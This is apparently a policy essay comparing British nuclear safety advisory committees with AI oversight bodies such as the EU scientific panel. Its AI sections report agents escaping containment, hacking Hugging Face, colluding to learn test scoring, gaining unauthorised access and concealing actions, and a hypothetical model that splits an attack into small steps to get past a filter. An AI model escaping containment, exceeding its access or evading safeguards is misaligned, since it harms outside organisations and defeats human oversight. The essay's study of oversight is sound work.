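The reviews are much worse at showing whether a committee made anything safer. An official who fixed a fault after a committee visit may have been planning the fix already, or may remember it as his own idea, while a committee member may remember it as the committee's achievement. Both may be sincere, and an interviewer can't easily tell who is right.

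Because the work is classified, Knight interviewed people from the defence nuclear community, including members of the committees he was reviewing. He invited the House of Commons defence committee to contribute, but it did not take part. He had also chaired another of the defence ministry's scientific advisory bodies. In 2022 the lead reviewer came from the environment department, but her two colleagues worked for the part of the defence ministry that sponsors the committee, though not in the sponsorship team. People this close to a committee understand its work, but they may also want to protect a friendly adviser or restrain a difficult one.

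Knight reported agreement that scrutiny was necessary, whereas the later team reported difficulty in naming results. Both could have been true in either year, so the two reviews do not show that the committee became less useful between 2014 and 2022. The difficulty may also have arisen because officials change jobs and forget. Several of Knight's interviewees had warned of "corporate amnesia" in the ministry, and one had trouble getting accurate records.

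It would be better to sample the recommendations and trace what the ministry did about each one, as Bowen and colleagues did for some of the US reactor committee's letters. The 2022 team planned to use annual reports and visit summaries, which would have been a good start, but the published summary includes no count of outcomes. Someone with security clearance could still trace the recommendations and publish only the totals.

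### The radioactive waste committee

In 2006 the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management recommended burying Britain's most radioactive waste deep underground, storing it safely until then, and doing more research. The UK government accepted this, although the Scottish government later chose to keep such waste near the surface. The committee now scrutinises the government's plans and those of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body in charge of cleaning up old nuclear sites.

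In 2012 the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) had a chair and 14 members, who each worked about a day a week, and two full-time staff. Its budget of £500,000 was nearly eight times what the defence committee spent. *Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) Triennial Review 2012* (2012) describes the review of CoRWM's work as "light touch". Officials from the sponsoring governments ran a three-week consultation, and nine organisations or individuals replied.

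The officials raised duplication more directly than Knight had, asking respondents to consider whether scrutiny was necessary beyond what the safety, security and environmental regulators already provided. Eight of the nine respondents thought the committee's functions were still needed. The ninth thought independent scrutiny was no longer necessary and that the government and the decommissioning authority could deal with the public themselves. Six of the nine thought an arm's-length body was the best way to provide the functions. These replies are a poor guide to wider opinion, because the respondents chose to write in and most had dealings with the committee.

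The replies did include some specific evidence. One respondent said the committee's comments on a safety case for an underground disposal site would help with future safety cases. The committee also advised on ethics and public engagement, which were outside the regulators' role. The officials blamed these issues for the failure of earlier disposal plans.

The strongest argument for the committee was public confidence. The government was relying on communities to volunteer to discuss hosting the site, and a representative of one of them called independent scrutiny "vital". The officials feared that abolishing the committee would make communities withdraw, would stall the search for a site and would even put new nuclear power stations in doubt. But nobody had measured public confidence in the committee, for example by asking residents whether they had heard of it or trusted it.

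The sponsoring governments also had an interest in the review's outcome, because they needed the committee to make their own policy credible. Their review praised it for keeping everyone informed of "the strong arguments for geological disposal", which is odd praise for a body whose job was to scrutinise the disposal programme. The committee might have received a worse review if it had changed its mind about geological disposal, even though doing so might have served the public better.

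### How the civil committee lost its line to ministers

Britain's civil nuclear committee never went through a triennial review because it closed before they began. *Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives the terms of the committee's earliest version under a 1959 law on licensing nuclear sites. That version directly advised the Minister of Power and the Scottish Secretary, and could raise matters with either of them unprompted. Its members included the physicist Sir John Cockcroft.

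A 1974 law created the Health and Safety Commission and, under it, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over nuclear licensing. The committee's terms did not change at first, but by late 1975 it was in practice also advising the HSE and its nuclear inspectors, according to Hansard (1975). It had met four times that year. It met for the last time in October 1976, and the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that a new committee would replace it. Hansard (1976) gives no reason for the change.

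The Commission set up the replacement ten months later, in August 1977. Under the terms in Hansard (1982), this committee advised the Commission, and ministers only "when appropriate", but it could still choose its own subjects. Ministers continued to consult it. In June 1981 the energy secretary asked it about the safety of pressurised water reactors, and it published its advice in December 1982.

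Britain later built a reactor of this type, Sizewell B, in Suffolk. Its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, relied on software, which was new at the time. Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher, sat on the committee for 15 years. In *nuclear energy*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Littlewood (2013) recalled that the committee played an important role in licensing the plant, particularly over the software, and that not everyone welcomed its involvement.

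This could be a good example of a complementary committee. An inspectorate used to pumps and pressure vessels might well have needed help with software, and Littlewood was a software expert. But he does not say in his message what the committee found or what changed in the design, and he was recalling his own committee's work many years later.

Littlewood wrote that the committee lost its direct access to ministers not long after the Sizewell B review. He offers no evidence beyond the timing that this was a punishment. The committee could no longer take a disagreement with the inspectors directly to a minister.

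### When and why it closed

Littlewood dates the closure to 2006, but the committee probably closed between July 2008 and February 2009, though it may have been winding down for some time. It still appears on the organisation chart in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* (2006), which international inspectors wrote after visiting the HSE that spring, though it could have closed later that year. However, the Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee's *The Siting of Nuclear Installations in the United Kingdom* (2008) is a numbered committee paper from July 2008. *Questions over closure of nuclear safety body* (2009) reports that Rob Gibson, a member of the Scottish Parliament, complained on 17 February 2009 that the committee had been shut down without a replacement.

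The official reason is harder to establish. Littlewood remembered being told that the closure was temporary and the committee would soon return in a new form. That explains why members might have accepted the decision, but not why the committee had to stop work in the meantime.

Littlewood suspected that the authorities did not want "busybodies" around while they prepared to build new reactors. An unnamed member quoted in Gibson's statement took a similar view, calling the committee "a potential pest". That member could have been Littlewood, so these may not be two independent opinions. The timing fits the suspicion. The Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's Third National Report* (2004) stated that Britain had no plans for new nuclear plants, but by early 2009 the government was pressing ahead with them.

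The timing also fits a more ordinary explanation. World Nuclear News' *Restructuring in UK nuclear regulation* reports that in 2009 the government proposed turning the HSE's nuclear directorate into a separate statutory corporation. Officials who expected to redesign the regulator might have postponed redesigning its advisory committee and never returned to it. Saving money is a less likely motive because the members were unpaid, although supporting them took staff time and the nuclear directorate had little to spare.

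We can't tell from this evidence whether someone wanted to silence the committee or just let it lapse. Closure was easy because the Commission had set the committee up without a statute, so ending it didn't require a vote in Parliament. By contrast, removing the US reactor committee's mandatory reviews of new reactors requires an act of Congress.

### What took its place

For several years the HSE had no standing committee to advise it on nuclear safety and bought outside advice instead. In September 2009 it hired two engineering consultancies, Frazer-Nash and Praxis, to help produce independent advice on parts of its assessment of two new reactor designs, the UK-EPR and the AP1000 (Process Engineering's *HSE commissions safety review of new nuclear reactors* (2009)).

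This practice predated the gap. The HSE's 2004 report already described a budget for outside support and standing agreements with bodies "known to be independent". Paid consultants can study a design in more detail than unpaid members, but they answer the regulator's questions and would not normally publish a letter pointing out its mistakes.

In 2016 ONR, which succeeded the HSE as nuclear regulator, set up a panel that restored some outside advice. The chief inspector chairs the panel, so it lacks the original committee's independence.

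### Did the closure do any harm?

The closure came at a risky time. In 2006 the IAEA's reviewers praised the expertise of the HSE's nuclear directorate but found it understaffed. Staffing was about 10% below the authorised level, which included 179 inspectors, and the directorate had itself concluded that it needed 192 even without new reactors to assess. In numerous technical areas, only one person had the necessary skills. No colleague was equipped to notice a hazard that person overlooked, so outside specialists could have been especially useful. They could not have done the missing inspectors' work, though, and the IAEA recommended that the directorate review where it needed more than one expert.

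Staff shortages were still a concern after the closure. Macalister (2009), in *Nuclear industry*, described overworked inspectors who lacked the time to assess the new reactors properly. However, Macalister also reported that the inspectors had raised a serious concern about the control systems of one new design. They did so without the committee, which had helped on a similar subject at Sizewell B.

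In November 2009 the HSE said it could not recommend either of the leading reactor designs because of wide-ranging safety concerns, according to The Guardian's *Designs for new UK nuclear reactors are unsafe*. Closing the committee had not made approval of new reactors easier, if that was what ministers intended. An IAEA team that returned in October 2009 also found that the regulator had made significant progress (IAEA, 2009).

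This evidence doesn't establish whether the closure did harm or good. The committee might have raised the same concerns sooner, or found others that the inspectors and their consultants missed. The regulator was also recruiting, reorganising and hiring consultants in the same period, and any of these could account for the progress.

The closure's effect on openness is also uncertain. Before it closed, the committee had published a summary of a leak from a pond at Sizewell, which lowered the water by about 33 centimetres. But World Nuclear News' *Old nuclear event in the open* reports that the public learned how serious the leak could have been only after a consultant for a local campaign made a freedom of information request. The closure therefore removed a source of public information, though in this case that source had not made the danger clear.

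Researchers could still learn from the committee's last papers, starting with the July 2008 paper on where to build nuclear plants. They could check whether its concerns later appeared in the regulator's guidance and, if so, whether the inspectors had already raised them. If the concerns never appeared, researchers could try to find out whether the inspectors had considered and rejected them, or whether no one remained to ask about them.

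## Which outside bodies now scrutinise AI developers and regulators

Britain's civil nuclear committee advised inspectors who carried on working after it closed. In artificial intelligence, outside experts already test models and investigate incidents, but few of them advise a regulator that could act on their findings. The clearest exception is the European Union, which has a standing panel of experts to advise a regulator that can demand information from AI developers.

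The table sorts the main bodies at the end of 2026 by the work they do.

| Body | Main work | Power over developers | Like a standing committee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Advises a regulator | None, but its alerts require a decision from the regulator | Yes |
| EU advisory forum | Advises a regulator | None | Partly, since it also represents industry |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Tests models | None | No |
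| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Tests models | None | No |
| METR (US non-profit) | Tests models and investigates incidents | None | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Audit a company | None in law | No |
| Board committees under the accord | Oversee their own company | Internal only | No, but close to an operator's own safety committee |
| UN scientific panel | Reports on the science | None | Partly, since it has no regulator to advise |

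### The EU's regulator and its first requests

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and AI acting outside human control.

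The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can first ask a developer for documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act, and that the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. A request comes with a deadline and a warning that misleading or incomplete answers may bring a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

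The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, had found the Office very cooperative before August. He takes the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their paperwork ready.

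The Office has also opened channels for complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, so the panel is less likely to be the first to raise a problem. Its members may, however, be better placed to judge whether a complaint is serious.

### Who sits on the scientific panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works, under Article 68 of the Act. The European Commission appointed 60 members, the maximum, on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Their tasks include warning the Office about risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and helping national authorities.

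During their term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The regulation has no equivalent of the waivers that let people with conflicts of interest sit on FDA committees. But it does not bar people who used to work for a developer. Someone also has to judge which contracts "could affect" a member's independence.

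The Commission has a good deal of control over the panel that advises it. It chooses the members and can dismiss one who breaks the rules. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The panel therefore doesn't have to find its own staff, but it has none who answer only to its members.

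At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from EU countries or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and no country may have more than three. Each of these countries should have at least one member if it has a suitable applicant. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) thought it might be hard to find a leading specialist in every small country. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the rules and to recruit people outside the big companies who had tested advanced models.

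The final list, published by the European Commission, includes at least one national of each of the 27 EU countries. We can't tell from this whether the Commission turned away better candidates. But the list does show that nationality is a poor guide to whether members think differently. The University of Cambridge reports that three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to the same research centre there, and two more used to. All five could satisfy the nationality rules and still share assumptions about which dangers matter.

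One panel member also has a role at the regulator. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission's list of panel members, updated in November, still included him. He may help the panel and the Office understand each other, but if the panel had to criticise an evaluation he had helped the Office design, he would be judging his own work unless he stood aside.

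### From a suspicion to a decision

Review by the panel is never mandatory, so a developer can release a model without it. Most of the panel's work depends on requests from the AI Office or national authorities. Its main independent power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the Office under Article 90.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* sets out two grounds for an alert. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can also issue one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for being classed as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. The second ground could matter if a company treated a model as ordinary and the panel thought it was much more capable.

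Members can start preparing an alert at any time without the Office's permission, so they can raise a hazard that the regulator has overlooked. But the Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so alerts they prepare on their own initiative are unpaid.

The panel also has difficulty obtaining evidence, because it cannot itself demand documents from a company. It can ask the Office to have the Commission request them, but the request must come from a *rapporteur*, the member formally appointed to lead a task, and a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) must agree. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the documents. The Office then has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses.

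The Commission's side appoints rapporteurs, so members who begin an alert on their own may have nobody entitled to request information. They would then have to rely on published research or volunteered information.

An alert also needs the votes of a majority of the whole panel, which is 31 people. If ten members were experts on biological risk and all of them were alarmed by the same model, they would still have to persuade 21 colleagues who know less about the subject. Unlike the ACRS's bylaws, the EU regulation does not provide for published dissents, although the panel could do so in its rules of procedure.

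The voting rule is hard to reconcile with the rule on confidential papers. Only the rapporteur and two other members who contribute to the task may see documents obtained from a company. At least 28 of the 31 people needed to approve the alert would therefore have to vote without reading those documents. They might trust their three colleagues, or reasonably hesitate to accuse a company on evidence they had not seen.

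The high threshold helps prevent false alarms, which could cost a developer money and use up the Office's time. The Commission's regulation justifies the majority vote by the possible consequences for the company. Two procedures can make a majority easier to reach. The panel's rules have to cover votes by silence, in which members who raise no objection normally count as agreeing. A group of three can also ask for a hearing with outside witnesses, if the chair agrees, and the Commission must publish the conclusions.

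After voting, the panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure system. The alert's minimum contents, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, include a contact at the company, the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when the information arrives.

The Office then decides whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or ask for changes. If it goes ahead, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

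This is a partial duty to respond. The Office cannot leave an alert unresolved for years, as NRC staff could with the ACRS's advice before Three Mile Island. It must give reasons for refusing to obtain papers, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where these would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", but alerts are not among the documents it has to publish. A closed alert and the Office's grounds for dismissing it could therefore stay out of public view.

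The Commission had not announced any qualified alerts by late November 2026. The panel may have issued one that was not made public, but the panel was less than six months old and still deciding what to work on first.

### The panel's first case

The panel's first significant work concerned accidents the regulator already knew about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before making the incidents public.

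Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies, and Constantin (2026) summarises that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of the panel on models escaping human control. The panel then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

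The question about every instance could be very useful, because a company might otherwise answer only about the breach that made the news. But the Commission doesn't identify which questions came from the panel, or whether Office staff had already drafted similar ones. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gives the panel a larger role, reporting that the Office sent the requests on the panel's advice. The Office could find out what the panel added by keeping its draft from before the meeting and comparing it with the version it sent.

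The case also raised doubts about the Act's scope. Some lawyers argue that it exempts models a company is still testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, Farrell argues that the Act covers risks from pre-training onwards if a company plans to release the model in the EU.

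Under the lawyers' reading, the Office would have little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. Under the official's reading, it could investigate, but only after an escape. In either case, the panel might issue a well-founded alert about a model in testing that the Office could not act on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for these models, which commits them to report serious incidents and take corrective measures, so the Office may get some answers without winning the legal argument.

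At the panel's first in-person meeting, on 23 November, members discussed the scope of their early work on model evaluation, cyber attacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Office described the scientific input it needed and invited members to propose topics. If the Office later accepts only the proposals it had already planned for, the panel's agenda will come to resemble that of the British defence committee after 2022.

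### A forum for industry and campaigners

The EU's second advisory body, the advisory forum, is far larger. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that it has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry. The forum covers the whole AI Act, including technical standards. EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

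On 16 November the forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Members then discussed AI companions and AI agents. The forum can tell the Office that a rule is unworkable or ignores a group of users. It isn't set up to check a safety analysis independently, since some of its members work for companies that the Act regulates. The forum and the panel have different members, so they are unlikely to duplicate much of each other's work. The panel's chair and vice-chair attended the forum's meeting to discuss how the two bodies could cooperate.

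### Government bodies that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but cannot license developers or order changes. According to Farrell, it responded to Anthropic's Mythos model within six days by publishing extensive tests of cyber capabilities, and the government then wrote to business leaders. He points out that this approach still depends on developers' goodwill. He wants the EU to combine its legal powers with British-style technical skill.

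The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, reports that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so these figures don't estimate how often the public version would do this. They suggest that the newer model depends more on its safeguards.

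A test of this kind produces new evidence, whereas a standing committee mostly examines evidence that a company or regulator has already gathered. Testers and reviewers are therefore less likely to miss the same things than two groups reviewing the same evidence. But there is no regulator's judgement for the institute to review, and OpenAI may have seen similar behaviour in its own tests.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The department asked it to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. Like the British institute, it is closer to a government laboratory than to a committee of outsiders.

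In the EU, the same experts can both advise and test, because the Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model on its behalf. If this could compromise a member's work on a related panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else. The Commission's AI Office has also published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop about the skills and independence such evaluators need.

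### Auditors and company boards in the United States

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the commitments are voluntary and have no formal enforcement mechanism.

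The board committees resemble the nuclear safety committees that British operators must set up under licence condition 13. Both advise or oversee from within the company and can review plans before anything goes wrong. However, the British nuclear regulator learns when an operator rejects serious advice. Without such a regulator, a company could ignore its committee's warning and outsiders might not know.

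An external auditor can see a company's confidential records and may discover that the company is not following its own safety policy. But an auditor whom the company chooses and instructs is less independent than a committee member.

Some states have turned to similar methods. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, provided for private organisations to certify AI developers (SB 813) and for a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405). A register could help exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. None of these arrangements creates an outside group to review a regulator's decisions.

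### What investigators found after the Hugging Face breach

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to find out how the test would be scored than to steal the answers.

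Agents that want to understand how they are scored may have a reason to break out even when they can't reach the answers, so OpenAI may need to do more than hide the answers better. METR inferred the agents' aims from what they wrote and did, so its interpretation could be wrong.

OpenAI and Redwood, another outside group, published reports on the same day as METR. Three investigations of one incident inevitably overlap, and the publication dates don't show who noticed what first. The outside reports may have been useful even where they agreed with OpenAI's, because OpenAI was describing its own failure.

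The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in August 2025, examined the same breach. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), announced the panel's first thematic brief on 21 September. The panel drew the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

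These two conclusions call for different responses. An inspector could check whether a company isolates its tests properly, but no similar routine check would show whether a training method produces deceptive agents. The UN panel can explain this to governments, but it does not review any regulator's decisions. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU panel, which can at least put questions to the AI Office.

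In October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which governments would eventually make public. If the registry included escapes that companies stopped before any damage occurred, researchers could check how often an outside body had warned of the weakness beforehand, without relying on the few cases that became public scandals.

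## Whether an AI safety committee would complement or duplicate a regulator

The EU already has an AI regulator with an expert panel alongside it. The United States has neither, but in 2026 several prominent people published plans for an AI regulator. Most of them gave more attention to overseeing developers than to overseeing the regulator.

### What people have proposed

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* comes closest to proposing a standing committee. The campaign group wants a licensing body that could order a developer to shut down a model. The body's Scientific Advisory Group would "work closely with the Board" and inform it about new capabilities, risks and safety measures. This would get advice to the people who can use it, but experts who help the board reach a decision are badly placed to criticise that decision afterwards.

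In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) outlines a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, write rules and impose penalties, and he cites the NRC as one of his precedents. In sixteen notes that he calls tentative, he mentions consulting the defence and state secretaries but not a panel of outside experts. He may think five commissioners would provide enough variety of opinion, but the NRC also has several commissioners, and they still receive advisory letters from the ACRS.

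*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls on Congress to create a security review agency with safeguards against capture by industry. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by developers and backed by Washington. It would test models for up to 30 days before release, and testing would be voluntary at first. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, so they would run the body rather than advise it. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

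In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis objects to a regulator that the White House would control, and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes both government and outside checks, with federal agencies defining hazard levels and independent examiners working inside the companies.

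Earlier writers often started from medicines regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explored FDA-style oversight for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build products on. The AI Now Institute (2024) replied that the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than foundation models, because a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use.

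*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes. It recommended that public bodies carry out the safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms under public oversight audit companies' security and governance.

### Why a committee might complement a new regulator

A new AI regulator would struggle to hire experts. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that most researchers able to evaluate advanced systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A regulator that can't match private-sector salaries might still get a professor to serve on an advisory committee for 20 days a year.

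However, the same shortage would affect the committee. If it excluded company employees, as the EU panel does, it would draw mainly on universities, where Hatheway says researchers depend on corporate partnerships for computing power. A professor could pass every conflict-of-interest test but still hesitate to annoy the company that supplies her computing power. Answering the committee's questions would also take testers' time, and a small regulator would have little of it to spare.

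The novelty of the technology is a better reason to have a committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science for assessing advanced models. Models become too capable for the tests, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Staff therefore have to make judgements that an outsider could usefully question, rather than just check a file against established rules. The ACRS tended to raise more issues when a reactor design was new.

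If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a committee's opinion may be no better than the regulator's. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to the nuclear industry's peer-review body warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". A confident letter from eminent people could lead a regulator to drop a valid concern. The committee could reduce this risk by stating what evidence would disprove each of its conclusions.

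Supporters can also argue that a committee would make political pressure visible. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 30 June. According to Rasser, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but the department had not officially published the letter. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

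The company had also been quarreling publicly with the Pentagon since March. Outsiders could not tell whether the government was responding to a serious danger, punishing a critic, or both. If a committee had examined the evidence and published its opinion, Congress and the public could have compared it with the official explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's system for AI medical devices the most accountable in its sample, and cites the agency's public advisory committees among the system's strengths.

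Secrecy limits this benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that tests of advanced models will produce findings valuable to national security. A committee might have to keep such findings secret, as Britain's defence nuclear committee does. It could still publish that it had reviewed a case, whether it agreed with the regulator and how many members dissented. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule for companies' records of their decisions, under which officials could classify a record's contents but not hide its existence.

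A president could also fill the committee with allies. Sunstein doubts that Congress could now create an independent AI commission, because the Supreme Court has rejected nearly all independent agencies. Congress might find it easier to protect the members of a purely advisory committee, since they would exercise no government power, but that argument would need testing in court.

### Why it might repeat work

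If governments adopted most of these proposals, the developer, evaluators working inside the company, a standards body, a government institute and the regulator could all test the same model, and an auditor would check the company's controls. A committee that then read the same test results would be the seventh group to review the model or the company, and would probably find little new.

But all of those six groups would examine the developer or its model, and none would assess whether the regulator had reached a sensible conclusion. Stein's division of labour has a similar gap, because public bodies would oversee the private auditors but nobody would oversee the public bodies' own tests. A committee could avoid most of the duplication by reviewing the regulator's reasoning instead of testing models itself.

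Finding members who weren't already serving elsewhere would be harder. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on both the UN and EU scientific panels, also belongs to the expert council that published an AI strategy for Europe in September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. He may be an excellent choice for each body, but the three bodies' reports are not independent opinions if his name is on all of them.

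A committee could recruit beyond the AI field. Someone who runs a hospital's computer network or investigates industrial accidents may know how safeguards fail without knowing how to train a model. Such members would need colleagues who understood the technical evidence, so a mixed committee makes more sense than one made up entirely of outsiders. The committee could also limit how many of its members sit on other AI bodies.

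The strength of the objection about money depends on the committee's size. The ACRS spent $5.4 million in 2023. If we assume an AI tester costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the same amount would pay for 18 testers, which could double the technical staff of a small regulator. Britain's defence nuclear committee spent about £65,000 a year, less than the assumed cost of one tester.

Extra testers would share managers and methods with the existing staff, so they might miss the same problems. But a regulator that can't yet run its own tests should hire testers before it sets up a large committee, because the committee would have little work to review.

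Rosenbacke and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on advice. They argue that the power to warn, audit or publish is not control unless someone can also stop the system. They want a supervisor inside each company with authority to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. All the companies would pay into a common fund for these supervisors, so that no company could punish its own supervisor by withholding money.

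A committee beside a regulator would not need a power the regulator already had, but a regulator may not use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A published warning from outside experts might have made FINMA act sooner, but it might also have frightened customers into withdrawing their money. An AI committee would face a similar problem if it found a weakness in a model's safeguards, because publishing the details could help attackers.

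### One case under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model has crossed a danger threshold because the model broke into a simulated hospital network without human help in the company's tests. The company wants to release the model with a filter that blocks requests for such attacks. The regulator's staff repeat the tests, find that the filter works and are ready to agree to the release.

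Both sets of tests are flawed because they stop after an hour. If the model ran for a day, it could divide an attack into small steps that the filter wouldn't recognise. A different model that needed three hours to break into the hospital would also pass, and its developer would have nothing to report.

The committee's 12 members each work 30 days a year, or 360 days in total. The regulator handles 36 releases a year, six of which seem novel.

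| | Reviews every release | Picks novel cases | Reviews methods once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any release the regulator handles | The committee's choice, based on a short notice of each release | A fixed date |
| Access | The developer's results and the regulator's draft | The same, plus interviews with testers and the right to request a new test | Test procedures and a sample of past files |
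| Members' time | 10 days per release | 60 days per case | 360 days per review |
| Time to finish | Three weeks, before release | Six weeks, before release | Four months, with no release waiting |
| Output | A short letter on each release | A detailed letter that the regulator must answer before deciding | A public report that the regulator must answer |
| What it repeats | The regulator's reading of every file | The regulator's analysis of six cases | A little casework, and some work by standards bodies |

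If the committee reviews every release, two members might spend five days each on this one. They could check that the results support the regulator's conclusion, but would have little time to question the test itself. They would see the same one-hour limit in every file and might come to regard it as normal. The committee would also review the three-hour model, which nobody had reported as dangerous, but would see only the reassuring result of the one-hour test.

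A committee that picks novel cases would almost certainly pick this one. With 60 days, its members could ask for a longer test, discover the problem with the filter and warn the regulator before the release. But they would probably overlook the three-hour model, because they would choose cases partly based on the flawed test.

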